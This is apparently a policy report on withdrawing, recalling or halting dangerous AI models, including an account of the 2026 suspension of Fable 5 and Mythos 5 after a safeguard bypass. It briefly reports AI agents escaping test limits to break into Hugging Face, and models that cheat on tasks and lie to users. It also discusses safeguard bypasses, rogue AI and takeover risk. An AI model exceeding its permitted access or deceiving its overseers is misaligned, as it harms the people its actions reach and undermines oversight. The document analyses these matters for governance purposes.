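The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that a file copies perfectly, which anyone can check, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that is still mostly in the future. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This matters for withdrawal because a technical plateau, a financial crisis or a new law could interrupt progress before dependence was complete. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives the historical example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its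 money to influence policy and culture. Many governments eventually restricted smoking, although Kulveit and colleagues could reply that those governments still needed their citizens.

Dependence on AI also grows gradually, so there is no single release after which recall is suddenly too late. Such dependence is a better reason to limit how far hospitals, banks and ministries rely on AI than to refuse any one model.

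### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the general problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. Designers could easily have changed it in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the effects are obvious, but other technologies have developed around the car, and changing it means changing them too.

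The dilemma helps explain why the first two premises tend to be true together. Widespread use both reveals what a technology does and makes it hard to remove.

Collingridge advised making decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply, keeping several options open, and preferring small units and low fixed costs. By this standard, publishing the weights of a powerful model is about the worst choice a developer can make, while keeping the model on its own computers and offering access to a limited number of users at first is a fairly good one. Collingridge did not recommend refusing new technologies, so anyone who uses his dilemma to argue for a general halt goes further than he did.

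Critics have found gaps in both Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy. Croy objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and that nobody can work out how much to spend on it if nobody can predict the technology's effects. He also thinks that what people know about most technologies falls between complete ignorance and knowledge that arrives too late. Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge wanted the people affected to have a say but never explained how to identify them or give them real influence.

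*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with the record of the following decades and finds it less disabling than its starkest version implies. Societies put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, but regulation did catch up. The article counts this pattern as a success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime. It also includes AI among the loosely defined technologies whose risks are especially hard to manage.

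### The case for a worldwide halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, thinks people will not be able to recover from mistakes with the most capable AI systems. He wrote "Shut it all down" in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, a March 2023 essay for *Time* magazine. In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which "it" is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of human extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

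MIRI's governance team has turned this position into a draft treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues argue that engineers do not write a model's behaviour by hand and mostly cannot interpret its weights, so they cannot adjust the weights to give the model a particular goal. Current models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, and Scher and colleagues consider these problems far easier than the ones to come. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone to stop people from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else. The hardest problems would probably appear only in systems so powerful that humanity could not recover from a failure. Engineers have learned much about aircraft safety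 from crashes, but on this account they could not learn about superintelligence in the same way.

Scher and colleagues also explain why governments should not wait for clearer signs of danger. Nobody can reliably predict when training will produce a dangerous ability, so a government that tries to stop at the last moment may stop too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models, and controlling use is more intrusive. Enforcement, which would rely mainly on tracking AI chips, also becomes harder with time. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds a year. At that rate, three years from now, the 16 advanced chips that the draft would let people keep outside monitored facilities could do what takes more than 400 today.

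The halt would have to be worldwide because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years. They therefore propose a coalition led by the two countries that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required. Existing models and specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis, could stay in use. Unlike a recall, the agreement targets systems that nobody has built yet. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that, if other measures failed, signatories could carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

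Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction, far below MIRI's figure of 90%, would justify the treaty, since regulators of nuclear power and other industries act on far smaller risks.

### When irreversibility justifies waiting

Irreversibility makes waiting more valuable only under certain conditions. Suppose, for example, that a model would bring benefits worth 10 a year for ten years if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it would bring no benefits and cause a loss of 500. The developer can release it now or spend a year testing it first, giving up that year's benefits.

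| Situation | Expected value of release now | Expected value of waiting a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harm is irreversible and testing reveals any danger | 40 | 81 |
| Harm is irreversible and testing reveals nothing | 40 | 31 |
| A recall limits the loss to 20 and testing reveals any danger | 88 | 81 |

Waiting is better only in the first case. If harm is irreversible, the year of testing is worthwhile if it would catch more than 18% of dangerous models. Waiting is also pointless if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime, because the same loss occurs anyway.

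Waiting may not provide the necessary information about AI. If harms appeared only after release, holding a model back would reveal none of them. The argument therefore needs a weaker first premise, that today's tests miss dangers that better tests could find. Amodei evidently believed this, since he asked Congress to fund research on measurement. Limited access to a hosted model can also provide some experience of how people use it while the developer keeps the weights.

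The early history of genetic engineering is an encouraging precedent. In the 1970s researchers suspended work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, while experts assessed the danger. They then resumed it under stricter laboratory rules, and the feared catastrophe did not happen. *Social Control of Technological Risks* concedes that this may have been luck. The pause was also easier to organise than one in AI would be, because the researchers were a small, close-knit group and public funders could put pressure on them.

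If the possible loss is extinction, refusing to release a model can be right even if people would learn nothing by waiting. If the loss in the example is 5,000 instead of 500, immediate release has an expected value of −410, so never releasing the model is better. The case for refusal then depends on the size of the risk, not on what people might learn. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller can accept that release is irreversible and still reject a halt.

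It is equally doubtful that others would wait. Senator Blumenthal told the 2023 hearing that he did not expect a pause, because AI companies were in a gold rush. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist and suggest building up to it in stages. A country that stopped alone would lose the benefits of new models and gain perhaps six months, which might be enough time to patch software but not to prepare for a pandemic.

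### What early refusal gives up

Those benefits could be very large. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Russell, who wanted strict rules and compulsory recalls, told senators that AI matching or exceeding human abilities in every relevant respect would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Amodei expected faster progress in medicine and education, and said he would not have founded Anthropic unless he believed that the benefits could outweigh the risks. Russell's figure is an estimate of AI's eventual value, not of what the next model would add, and a temporary halt would mostly postpone that value. But the delay would also be irreversible for anyone who died of a disease that a more capable model would have helped to cure. Croy made a similar point about technology in general, arguing that it can be reasonable to give up some flexibility for speed when a problem is as urgent as finding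 a cure for AIDS.

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice beneficial abilities, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. They would still allow existing models and specialised systems, which reduces the loss, but the most valuable future systems may well be general ones above the limit. Their main reply is that racing towards superintelligence would be riskier still. They intend the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, but it might be difficult to end even then. According to MIRI, the United States and China would both have to consent to fundamental changes to the agreement. A country could leave only after giving a year's notice, during which the agreement's governing bodies could act to ensure that it did not keep the means to build a superintelligence.

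## The view that withdrawal is usually the wrong remedy

Those who want to recall dangerous models and those who want to refuse them in advance agree that governments should act on the model itself. Another group, largely programmers, security engineers and policy researchers, would leave most models available, regulate what people do with them, and strengthen whatever attackers might target. They have three arguments, and one can accept any of them without the others. The arguments apply to orders that take an ability away from everyone or stop a developer from publishing a model that has it. They do not apply to a developer replacing a faulty version of its own hosted model.

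### Rules for uses instead of models

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill on large AI models that the governor later vetoed. In *Politicians can't change math*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) wrote that the bill would require developers to declare, under penalty of perjury, that a model had no hazardous ability, even after someone had changed up to a quarter of its weights. He argued that nobody could honestly promise this about a published model, because changing fewer than 0.1% of the weights can transform how a model behaves. He compared the bill to making microwave manufacturers liable for ovens that customers had rebuilt. Manufacturers would stop selling ovens, and people would have to take their food to a microwaving service. Howard wanted laws against harmful uses, such as election interference or discriminatory screening of job applicants, and was open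 to holding developers responsible for models that nobody had altered.

Howard is right about the weights, but this does not settle what the law should be. If nobody can guarantee that a published model is safe, legislators could stop asking for guarantees or bar developers from publishing the most dangerous models. Howard recognised this choice, telling readers they could have assurance against harm or access beyond the big technology companies, but not both.

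In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, gives each party duties that match the decisions it controls. The developer is responsible for training, testing and the decision to publish. A site that distributes models is responsible for providing information about their origin and checking the files. A company that builds a product with the model is responsible for deciding which data and tools the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

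Buytaert once wanted an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for software. He gave up the idea because the agency approves a drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has too many uses to list. He now prefers to compare AI with cars. Governments set safety standards for vehicles, test drivers, limit how much they may drink and license bars. In many US states, a bar is liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then injures someone.

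Governments regulate some chemicals in the same way. Despite bans on DDT, the Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, still lets countries spray it against mosquitoes that carry malaria. Such rules work when officials can see who is using the product, so they should work fairly well for a bank that uses AI to assess loans or a hospital that uses it to read scans, whether the model is hosted or open-weight.

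Restrictions on use work much less well against people who ignore them. Someone who plans to release a pathogen is already willing to commit murder, so a ban on misusing AI would do little more to deter them. Traffic law can tolerate some drunk drivers because each of them can kill only a few people. The rules on DDT are enforceable partly because very few factories make it. Neither is true of a highly capable open-weight model on a private computer.

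Buytaert accepts that publication may be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control. He would therefore let a government block a release in rare cases. The government would need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or something comparable, much easier than closed models and other available tools already do. It would also need clear evidence that blocking the release would "meaningfully reduce that danger" and not just send people to another country or distributor.

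The second condition resembles Maldonado's test of whether an ability is already available elsewhere. Like that test, it would justify fewer restrictions as other models improve.

Rules on use also assume that the danger comes from somebody's purpose, but OpenAI's agents had no malicious user when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Buytaert starts from the premise that people, not models, decide what a model can reach. OpenAI had set those limits for its test, and the agents got around them. His principle is still a sensible basis for blaming OpenAI, which controlled the test. It is less useful for prevention, because permissions and isolation protect people only while the model cannot defeat them.

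### Whether withdrawal disarms defenders

After the US government's June 2026 order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, more than 80 security leaders signed an open letter objecting to it, organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer. They wrote that the order "has taken the best models away from defenders", according to Cybersecurity Dive. They argued that attackers could easily replace what the government had removed, so the order made computers less safe.

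The government had acted after researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. In the interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos said the researchers had got the model to find individual flaws in code and write short demonstrations of how to exploit them. He said OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older Opus models and several Chinese models would do the same. Amazon did not claim to have made Fable search a huge program for hours and then write a complete, working attack, which is what Mythos does best.

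In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, also cites a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute. GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step attack in two of ten attempts, and an early version of Mythos did so in three. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models, and Krikorian does not claim that they are equal, but the result suggests that Anthropic was no longer the only company whose models could do this.

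The benefit to defenders is also well documented. With early access to Mythos, the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release. Stamos thinks current models find bugs better than nearly all human experts, and far more cheaply. He also thinks defenders need them to detect attacks and respond quickly, because patching alone will not keep up.

If other models are almost as good, defenders can switch to them too and lose little when one is withdrawn, which weakens the claim that withdrawal hurts them. Stamos could reply that the rivals matched Fable on the simple tasks in Amazon's report but not on harder defensive work. A hospital may also have to use approved suppliers, while a criminal can use anything. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* quotes a security executive who said that policy binds defenders but not attackers. Still, Fable had been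 public for less than a week, and Stamos thought it lucky that nobody had yet built critical systems around it. The order probably set back defenders' future work more than it reduced the protection they already had.

Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, is a close parallel. In the 1970s its manufacturer withdrew it in several countries after patients in Finland died from a collapse in their white blood cells. But it helped some patients whom no other drug helped, so in 1989 the United States approved it for them. For decades, pharmacists there could supply it only if regular blood tests showed that the patient's white blood cell count was high enough.

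A developer can treat a hosted model similarly by checking who its users are, recording what they do and cutting off those who misuse it. Anthropic had already done something like this with Mythos in its early-access scheme, Project Glasswing. The comparison with drugs supports keeping the model available to people who need it, but not offering it to everyone. It no longer holds once a developer publishes the weights, because no one can then control who uses the model.

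Stamos does not reject every government shutdown. He told Hendrix that when the FAA grounds a Boeing aircraft, Boeing knows why and what it must do to get the aircraft flying again. Anthropic, by contrast, had no written standard to meet. Stamos wanted the government to write one and enforce it only against models that can produce complete, working attacks. Krikorian likewise asked for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and an independent check. Part of their objection is therefore to how the government withdrew the models, and a better law could address that part.

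The rest of the argument applies mainly to software, where finding a flaw is the first step in both attacking and repairing a program. It is much weaker for pathogens, because defences against them take much longer to build.

### Resilience and the pace of institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Such technologies can transform a society, but only as fast as people build products with them and organisations change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. They therefore recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if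 AI turns out to be normal.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026) that slow adoption does not protect anyone from criminals, who have no organisation to reform before they attack. Their case on misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on what society does to help defenders. They would offer security testing to schools, hospitals and power grids as well as to technology companies, and reward experts who report flaws. They would also screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, because a biological attack requires supplies, equipment and practical skill as well as information. These measures would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

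They compare this with earlier dangers from software. When worms began to spread across the internet, causing billions of dollars in damage, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically and paid people to report bugs. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Programs that find flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders now use them as standard tools. The US government did try to restrict encryption software, with export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer, but courts and later administrations reversed most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

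These precedents show that a society can absorb a powerful tool that anyone can copy, although Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that government help might have reduced the damage. The precedents fit AI's dangers to computer systems well, but its biological dangers less well. The worms cost a great deal of money, but people could restore the infected computers. Encryption mainly protects people, so its spread strengthened defence, which the spread of a model with expert knowledge of biological viruses might not do.

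Another argument for resilience, which does not depend on history, is that a fixed level of AI ability becomes harder to control over time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes controlling a fixed level of ability from controlling the most advanced models. The most advanced models become more expensive to build, but any given level of ability soon becomes cheap to match, as Scher and colleagues also warn. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. To keep one dangerous ability away from terrorists indefinitely, a government would have to monitor more and more people. She compares this to a world in which bombs needed so little uranium that officials had to watch everyone with a large garden.

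Toner still supports limited measures to lengthen what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a new ability's first appearance and its general availability, in which defenders can prepare. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also presented adaptation as a complement to controls on models. Even the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), which opposes long-term restriction because it concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

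Defenders may well not finish in time. By late May 2026, according to Krikorian, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, but their maintainers had patched only 97, about 6%. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested".

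This is a serious problem for anyone who stresses how slowly institutions change, because institutions also have to do the defending. A hospital that takes ten years to adopt AI may be just as slow to replace its old software. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government is poor at the sustained, coordinated work that resilience requires, and that this is partly why a single order against an AI company looks attractive. The Stimson Center notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the main US civilian cybersecurity agency for 2027. If governments neglect defence, withdrawing a model for a few months mostly postpones the harm, but so does leaving it available and hoping defenders catch up.

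Resilience may offer some protection even when the danger comes from the AI itself. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes monitoring the production equipment used in bioengineering, which would make it harder for a rogue AI or a terrorist to obtain a pathogen. But people can close only so many such routes in advance. Toner excludes AI takeover from her argument because people have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further, disputing both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without first giving it the right goals.

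### What would change their minds

Buytaert wrote that, as of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that made catastrophic harm much easier, but he thought it "just a matter of time". He therefore expects the first half of his test to be met, and his opposition to blocking releases would then depend on whether a block could still work. Stamos thinks the ability that matters is writing complete, working attacks. But he expects freely available Chinese models to be well past Mythos within a year, and he thinks controls on that ability would look silly after that.

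In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation that will test whether AI can automate AI research, partly to "get early warnings of AI's potential impacts". In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI has improved rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, but see a growing gap between its performance on these and on open-ended work. In their first trials, which they plan to repeat with better models, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had produced.

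Writing a good paper unaided is a demanding test, and AI could greatly speed up research inside a company before it could pass. New dangerous abilities might then arrive faster than hospitals, water companies and governments could prepare for the previous ones. Toner does not expect adaptation to be enough if several such threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil.

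## Who can switch an AI system off

A dangerous product can stay in use because nobody can remove it. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic take its two newest AI models, both hosted, offline in a single evening. The case is the best evidence so far on the first three enabling conditions: people can trace the harm to the product, an authority has the power to order its removal, and few parties control the supply.

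### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times in advance and heard no objection.

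The warning came from Amazon, which had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, rented computers to it and sold Fable 5 to its own cloud customers. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's researchers found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding with White House officials on a call about another matter. According to Axios, at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning.

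On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that the caller did not describe. Anthropic left them up, and at 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

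Under the order, Americans could still use both models. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Lutnick apparently wanted this. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

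In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, one user, Willison (2026), published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute. The model answered just before 9:58 pm. At 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived, the script got an error message that advised him to use Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model. The Next Web (2026), citing the company's status page, reported that Amazon's cloud customers were affected too.

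Restoring the models took much longer. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already dealt with the problem, but the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, wanted further changes. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained barred. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, probably because officials could name everyone who would use it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

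Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refused more requests for harmless programming help. It promised government testers computing power for joint research and earlier access to its most capable models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls. The law firm Spencer Fane pointed out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Lutnick had set no criteria for doing so and had given Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

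### Control of the supply

The condition that few parties control the supply was almost fully met. The public could reach Fable 5 only through Anthropic and the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft. To withdraw it, these companies did not have to write to customers or wait for them to respond, as carmakers did when recalling Takata's airbags. Even the Airbus recall of 2025 gave airlines two days to comply.

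When an AI system is sold through a cloud partner, that partner can also switch it off. Amazon's cloud business offered Fable 5 in two ways, one of which kept customers' data inside Amazon's own systems (AWS, 2026). If Anthropic had defied the order, officials could presumably have turned to the cloud companies. Amazon had also tested the model it was selling, whereas pharmacists do not usually test the drugs they sell. Amazon's warning is somewhat more credible because the company stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered.

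The order restricted who could use the two models, but it did not require Anthropic to stop running them or delete their weights. The company's American staff could lawfully have kept using both. Restricting access is enough when the danger comes from customers, but it would have done little about OpenAI's agents, which broke into Hugging Face the following month from inside a test that no customer could access.

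Fable 5 was also unusually easy to withdraw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but they had only had access for three days. All of Anthropic's older models stayed available, and the suspension ended before most customers would have had to rebuild anything. The suspension is therefore weak evidence about withdrawing a system that businesses and public services have relied on for years.

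### A borrowed power

No US statute provides for recalling an AI model. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. The Commerce Department therefore used export law, which Krikorian called "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that export regulations allow the department to send a company an "is informed" letter, telling it that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. Officials had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*,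 the earlier letters concerned particular customers, so an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

The law probably does not extend this far. The main objection in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is that a user who types a question and reads the answer has not received any controlled technology. Showing secret source code to a foreign engineer counts as an export under the law, even inside the United States. But a Fable user sees neither the code nor the weights, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to everyone who was not American or a lawful resident.

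The government could reply that access allows distillation, which passes on part of the technology. It could also reply that some answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they helped someone develop software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein considers this second reply arguable. But the House of Representatives had voted in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought the existing law did not cover it. A customer sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably made the case much less urgent.

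The condition that an authority can order removal was therefore met in practice, though perhaps not in law. Formal power clearly mattered, because Anthropic had resisted several hours of persuasion and a deadline given by phone but obeyed a letter backed by criminal penalties, even though it thought the letter was wrong. Other companies noticed this. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, at the government's request, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

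Relying on export law leaves gaps, however. Lutnick's order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. If developers learn to verify nationality, the same order would leave a dangerous model available to most people in the United States. Export law is also meant to keep technology from foreign adversaries, so it is poorly suited to models that endanger people at home or act on their own. The AI Kill Switch Act would fill these gaps with a power designed for the purpose. The government has mixed views on such switches. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a week before the order, a presidential memorandum told agencies to make sure that no supplier could disable AI that the military depends on.

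### How much evidence a recall needs

The two sides never agreed on whether Fable 5 was dangerous. Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the order. The fullest public explanation came from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, that the result could make a cyberweapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, adds that officials reportedly worried about unauthorised access from China. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On this view, the underlying model was so capable that any gap in its safeguards was serious, regardless of what people had obtained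 through it so far.

Anthropic replied that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that rival models could find them too. It later tried to reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report with other models, and every model it tested succeeded, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller ones. Before the launch, outside experts and government testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it.

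Anthropic's comparison is good evidence of what the technique had produced, but weaker evidence of what a more persistent attacker could have got from Fable with it, which seems to have been the government's real concern. Later statements from the two sides do not settle the matter. A US official said that government experts had found Anthropic's first repairs inadequate, whereas Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The official told Axios that the government had also run its own tests before the order, but the results are not public.

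Merck had much firmer evidence when it withdrew Vioxx. It had counted real injuries in its last trial, and the placebo group showed how many would have happened without the drug. With Fable, Anthropic knew of no case of anyone using a bypass to do harm.

Requiring evidence from a trial would set too high a standard for AI, and Onakpoya and colleagues found that most drug withdrawals did not meet that standard either. But even a case report describes a patient who has already been harmed. Amazon's report was more like a failed crash test, which shows before anyone is hurt that a protection can fail. Regulators can reasonably act on a crash test, and they may have to when the risk is a rare catastrophe, because waiting for injuries would defeat the purpose. However, they normally publish the procedure and the pass mark in advance, and the Commerce Department had published neither for AI models.

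In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what threshold of evidence he had applied, who had carried out the technical evaluations, whether he had judged all models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction removed. One of the four, Lieu, sponsored the kill switch bill, so someone can evidently want a strong power to shut models down and still object to how the government imposed this restriction.

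Anthropic has since begun drafting part of the missing standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It proposes to score each way of bypassing a model's safeguards on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

The first point serves the same purpose as a placebo group, since it measures how much the model adds to a danger that exists anyway. If Anthropic's comparison with other models was right, Amazon's finding would have scored low on this point. The proposal does not settle what score would justify a government order, because the companies drafting it intend it mainly to guide their own responses. Those companies also sell the models that would be judged under it. The proposal also covers only misuse, but a model that hid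 its actions from its developer might cause harm without anyone bypassing its safeguards.

The evidence needed to withdraw a model also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Because a developer can restore a hosted model quickly, weak evidence may justify suspending it for a few days while experts test it, but an indefinite ban needs much stronger evidence. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", so the government had no deadline for producing better evidence or lifting the order.

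### From one model to the whole class

All three conditions are harder to meet for advanced AI as a class. Lutnick's letter did not affect the models of OpenAI, Google or any Chinese developer, and no authority has power over all of these developers.

Tracing harm to a class also takes a different kind of evidence. Chemists could blame CFCs as a group because they all carried chlorine into the upper atmosphere, where it destroyed ozone, so governments did not have to test each gas separately. The nearest equivalent for AI is the argument by Scher and colleagues that today's training methods cannot reliably give any model the goals its developers intend. If that is true, it applies to every advanced model, but researchers are far more divided over it than chemists eventually were over chlorine.

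The condition about supply is the most promising, because advanced models all need large numbers of specialised chips. A few companies design these chips, and Nvidia alone has over 80% of the market for AI accelerators, according to MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. Chipmakers print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. Most of the finished chips go into very large data centres.

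ASML is the narrowest of these chokepoints, but halting its deliveries would also take the longest to have an effect, because fabs would continue to use the machines they have. If the fabs stopped, no new chips would be made, but existing chips would still run existing models. An order can stop a model that is already in service only at the data centre.

CFC production was also concentrated, though less so than lithography is. DuPont, the largest producer, made about a quarter of the world's supply, and a modest number of other chemical companies made most of the rest. Controlling production worked even though old refrigerators kept their gas, because that gas did not become more harmful with age. A ban on chip production alone would leave existing chips in place, and those would become more dangerous. As developers find more efficient methods, the same chip can train or run a more capable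 model each year. DuPont also expected to sell the replacements for CFCs, while a chip company would have nothing comparable to sell during a halt.

### What a halt would require

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) worked out what governments would need to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. They work at MIRI, which advocates a halt, so they have little reason to exaggerate the obstacles. They list 35 measures and rate how ready the technology for each is, but not whether governments would agree to it. By their preliminary estimates, 15 measures face no technological hurdles, 12 need significant work, and eight lack even a working prototype.

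| Measure | Technological readiness |
|---|---|
| Track shipments of AI chips through makers and distributors | High |
| Shut down fabs in a way that other countries can verify | High |
| Monitor or restrict computing at the data centre | High |
| Move AI chips into a small number of registered data centres | Medium |
| Restrict chipmaking equipment and materials | Medium |
| Protect model weights from theft | Medium |
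| Build chips that report their own location | Low |
| Monitor or restrict consumer computers | Low |

To prevent new models, governments must restrict training. If a dangerous model already exists, they must restrict inference (running the finished model) and perhaps also further training that can give it new abilities. Withdrawal in the ordinary sense mostly means restricting inference, which is harder to control than training because running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

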